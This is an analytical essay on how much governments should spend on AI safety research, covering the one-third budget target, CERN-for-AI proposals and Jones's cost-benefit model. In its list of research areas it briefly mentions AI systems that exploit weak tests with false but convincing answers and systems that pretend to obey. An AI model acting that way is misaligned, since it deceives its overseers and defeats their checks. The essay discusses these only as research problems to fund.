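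Companies could pay for safety research without doing it themselves. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has suggested that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, could fund the research, as Gilson (2026) reported. A public institute could then grow with the industry without drawing on general taxation. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against using general taxation than against the size of the institutes.

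Even with more money, funders might also struggle to find enough skilled people. In summer 2023 MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, received 460 applications and accepted about 60. This suggests that the shortage was probably of experienced researchers to supervise applicants, and grants cannot quickly increase their number. Yet the British institute hired more than 100 technical staff, partly because it could pay for them. Access to models is harder to secure with money, because a larger budget does not oblige companies to share them.

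Even with these replies, a ratio doesn't measure how much a government should spend. That depends on how large the risk is and how much spending would reduce it. In about a third of the 10 million simulations Jones ran, the best amount to spend on reducing AI's risk to human survival was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not work, even though the ratio would have been just as lopsided.

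A spending ratio would also mislead if a company followed Russell's own approach to safety. He thinks it hopeless to build AI systems first and make them safe afterwards, and wants developers to design systems they can prove are safe. The company's safety spending would then be part of its ordinary research budget, so the ratio would make it appear to neglect safety.

Ratios are more useful for showing a funder's priorities within a single budget. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS. The $25 million to $35 million of identifiable safety money in 2024 is about 1 per cent of that. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* estimated that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

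## How much did advocates say governments should spend?

Some of the best-known researchers in AI asked for far more than the $84 million or $100 million later proposed for the US institute. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Others wanted governments to build a shared laboratory like CERN, the European particle-physics centre. Economists tried to calculate the right sum from the value governments place on a human life.

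### A third of research budgets

The authors included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and a Nobel laureate, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. They listed six areas of research that the money should support:

- overseeing AI systems that can exploit weak tests, for example by giving false but convincing answers
- making systems behave reliably in unfamiliar situations
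- understanding how models work internally
- reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many populations AI will affect
- detecting dangerous capabilities earlier
- preparing for failures so far seen only in theory, such as a system that pretends to obey

*Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, just before the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its 25 authors thought governments had done too little since Bletchley, according to the University of Oxford (2024). They kept the one-third target and added that governments could offer prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once someone invents it.

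The 1 to 3 per cent estimate of safety's share of AI publications appears only in the *Science* version. Bengio and colleagues took it from two counts of research papers, one by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and one by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The counts are reasonable evidence that safety is a small part of the field, but they don't measure spending, and companies don't publish all their safety work. The target also covers "ethical use", so it is broader than the safety research in the estimate.

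The only reason they gave for choosing a third was that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but the comparison is loose, since a third for safety could leave twice as much for capabilities. They didn't estimate in either version what a fifth or a half would achieve, so the figure is better read as a statement of priority than as a calculation. The IDAIS (2023) statement, by Chinese and Western scientists, was stricter. It called for companies to spend a third of AI research money on safety alone, and for governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

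CSIS puts US non-defence AI research at $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and a third of that is $1.1 billion. The $3.3 billion was President Biden's request, although CSIS describes it as money invested. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists $3.316 billion as the 2025 request and $2.978 billion as the amount enacted for 2024. A third of the enacted amount is $993 million. President Trump requested $2.8 billion for 2026, according to NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), and a third of that is $933 million.

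The "non-defence" label is doubtful too, because NITRD's list of agencies includes parts of the Defense Department. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* shows $547 million for the department, including DARPA, in 2025, counting only projects mainly about AI. Without that money, a third of the 2025 request would be about $920 million.

The US target was therefore about $1 billion a year, or 28 to 40 times the federal safety research that could be identified in 2024. Funding it from the existing budget would have required heavy cuts to other research. The target was almost as large as the $1.12 billion that the National Institutes of Health alone planned to spend on AI work for 2025. Much of that work applies AI to medicine and does little to make frontier models more powerful. The argument that safety spending should match capabilities spending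 is therefore stronger for AI companies than for public funders.

Congress could have avoided such cuts by increasing the whole research budget. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended raising non-defence AI research funding to $32 billion a year by 2026. A third of that would have been nearly $11 billion, but Congress never provided close to the full amount.

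No government or leading AI company is known to have adopted the one-third target. The closest commitment came earlier, in July 2023, when OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because the pledge covered only existing computing power, it became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research.

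Any fixed share would also be hard to enforce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that it is difficult to tell safety research from capability research, and that real safety research can make models more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A company or agency could meet much of a one-third target by relabelling work it already planned to do.

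### A CERN for AI

CERN is a laboratory near Geneva whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators that would be too expensive for most of them to build alone. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954. Researchers from many universities use its machines. Its founding convention bars military work and requires it to make its results public.

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to share the cost of computing power, but they disagree about how to use it. Some want a safety laboratory that would study AI models and look for ways to make them reliable. Others want a public developer that would train its own frontier models, which would give governments an alternative to private companies but could also add to the competition.

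The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed an institution that would do both. Its first report, *CERN for AI*, published under its earlier name, the International Center for Future Generations, made trustworthy AI the institution's core mission. The institution would pursue several lines of research at once, in case some failed. The think tank asked for €30 billion to €35 billion ($32 billion to $38 billion) over three years so that researchers would have competitive computing power.

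*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then set out how such an institution might work. In its summary, the Centre for Future Generations promised researchers autonomy as well as resources. It also argued that Europe's technology industry suffered from fragmented markets, scattered investment and too little venture capital, and that a large public project could help it catch up.

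Only part of the sum would count as safety spending, because much of the computing power would go towards building general-purpose AI. If a third of the budget went to safety, in line with the target of Bengio and colleagues, safety would get at least $3.6 billion a year, about 40 times the British institute's budget for 2025–26.

Other proposals focused more on a single purpose. The IDAIS scientists wanted a global network of institutions dedicated to AI safety research and governance. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article published by Science|Business, called for a pan-European research centre to restore the continent's "technological sovereignty", which is mainly an argument about dependence on foreign technology. A US congressional commission on China went furthest towards public development in 2024, when it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project,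 which built the first atomic bombs, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual work.

The European Commission has since put most of its money into computing power. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion from public and private sources. It includes €20 billion ($23 billion) for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*. The Commission also announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) to help scientists use AI. The Centre thought RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designed it well. Neither programme is a safety laboratory, although researchers could use the gigafactories for safety work.

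Even supporters of public research disagreed about whether Europe needed something new. Kimmo Koski, head of Finland's CSC computing centre, said the EU should make better use of EuroHPC, its existing supercomputing partnership, "instead of reinventing the wheel" (Research Professional News, *Cern for AI seen as a positive step*, 2025). Using existing machines would be cheaper and faster, but wouldn't by itself give safety researchers a larger budget or access to companies' models.

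The cost of a public developer would also keep rising. The think tank's figure of €10 billion to €12 billion a year was only about 6 per cent of the capital spending reported by the four largest American technology companies in 2024, so a public laboratory could fall behind them even with a very large budget. A laboratory that only studied existing models would need less money, but would depend on companies for access to the newest ones.

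Judging by CERN's history, starting a new institution takes years. European governments set up a provisional council for CERN in 1952, and its first accelerator began operating in 1957. In the five years from 2019 to 2024, AI went from models that could barely write a coherent page to ones that could pass professional exams. A laboratory agreed on at Bletchley might have opened too late to help with the models governments were worried about, though it could still have worked on their successors.

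CERN's openness is harder to copy because a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are valuable to criminals and hostile states. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to protect the weights from determined states without government help. A public developer might protect them better, but the secrecy needed would conflict with CERN's publishing rules and make outside checks harder.

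A public project could also speed up the technology it was supposed to make safe. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless government project could damage national security more than leaving development to companies would. She recommends a board with legal power to block training runs, rules for stopping the project in an emergency, and separate teams to manage and monitor risks. These safeguards are much easier to write into a founding law than to add once governments are racing each other.

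### What the value of a life implies

A cost-benefit analysis estimates how much it is worth paying to avoid a harm. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) used the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a statistical life when they judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). As a precedent, Jones noted that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

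The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right budget also depends on how much risk each dollar removes. Jones's simplest calculation assumes that spending 1 per cent more lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level. He multiplies that responsiveness (0.01) by the size of the risk (1 per cent) and the value of an average American's remaining life (180 times yearly consumption), which gives a budget of 1.8 per cent of income.

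The full model has a single risk of extinction ten years from now, and people spend a share of their income each year to reduce it. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations in the baseline, and still finds that the best amount is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, or about $4.9 trillion for the United States. He then changes one assumption at a time:

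| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
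| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend rises with the size of the risk, but it can fall when spending is more effective, because a smaller sum then removes most of the avoidable risk. The best amount is zero if the initial risk is only 0.1 per cent, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

In the 10 million simulations, Jones drew the values at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In about 65 per cent of the runs, it was at least 1 per cent of GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year. In about a third it was zero, and in fewer than 2 per cent it fell in between. When he let the risk go as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

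The baseline result seems inconsistent with Jones's starting figure of $100,000 for the value of removing all of the risk. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and remove only a third of the risk. The model appears to compare the value of a life with one year of spending rather than ten.

If the model counted all ten years, the baseline level of spending would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending would start to be worth its cost at a risk of roughly 2.5 per cent, which is still below the median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, in a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers. The case for large spending therefore still holds for people who accept those estimates, but not for everyone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent.

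Jones's simpler calculation needs the same adjustment. His 1.8 per cent is a share of one year's consumption, about $1,000 a person. Spread over ten years, that is $100 a person a year, or $34 billion a year for the United States, more than 30 times the one-third target. The simpler calculation gives a positive answer because it assumes that small sums do much more good than they do in the full model, and there is little evidence on which assumption is right.

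Estimates of how much safety research reduces risk vary widely. In one scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, moving computing power from customers to early safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 per cent. That is far more risk reduction for the money than Jones assumes, but the model is based on judgments about risk rather than measured results.

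Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimated that even with a 1 per cent risk of extinction, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. Their calculation compares a future with the risk to one in which spending has removed it completely. The estimate is therefore the most that success would be worth, rather than a sensible budget for research that might fail.

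Governments usually spend far less than these amounts on unlikely disasters. The United States spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defence from 2015 to 2024. In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, Chevalier (2025) calculated that this implied a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. One explanation is that every country benefits when one of them deflects an asteroid, so each has a reason to let others pay. AI safety research has the same problem. Even so, the United States spent roughly $300 million on asteroid defence in 2025, 30 times the AI institute's ceiling.

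Another objection is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post about Jones's paper noted that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than $10 million. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was using the standard methods of American policymakers, who count American lives. The comparison is also flawed, because $10 million is the most a government would pay to save a life and $5,000 is what saving one costs.

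A fairer comparison would use the cost of saving a life through AI safety work. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* puts it at about $375, against $4,500 for global health, counting only people alive today. But nobody has measured how much AI risk a given grant removes, while researchers have tested bed nets and vaccines in large trials. A donor who wants reliable results therefore has good reason to choose global health, but a government deciding how to protect its own citizens rarely weighs AI safety directly against foreign aid.

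### How much could researchers have used?

DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column, points out that Jones doesn't say how to spend so much money. It suggests salaries for leading computer scientists, diplomats to negotiate treaties, and computing power. In 2023–24 the shortage of researchers would have been the first obstacle. At IFP's cost of $457,000 per staff member, $1 billion a year would employ about 2,200 people, twice as many as worked on AI safety worldwide in 2025. One per cent of American GDP would employ nearly 680,000.

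The one-third target was more practical than these headcounts make it look. It covered ethical use as well as safety, so it could have supported many academics already working on bias, reliability and privacy. Governments could also have spent part of the money on computing power rather than staff. Prizes and advance market commitments would have cost them little until someone produced a result, and could have drawn in researchers from other fields.

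Applications also suggest that some capacity was going unused. The MATS training programme turned away about 400 people in summer 2023. Even a quarter of them would have been a large addition to a field of several hundred, if they could have found supervisors. Some were probably unsuitable, however, and a training place is different from a research grant.

The field's growth suggests roughly how much new money it could have used at first. The number of people working on AI safety grew by about 40 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, which implies roughly 560 people in 2023 and 780 in 2024. Paying for the 220 extra people at IFP's rate would have cost about $100 million a year. If better funding had doubled the growth rate, the cost would have been about $200 million, plus any computing power beyond IFP's allowance. By 2024, the field could therefore probably have used at least ten times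 the US institute's yearly ceiling in new money, but not the whole $1 billion unless much of it went to computing power or to research on ethical use.
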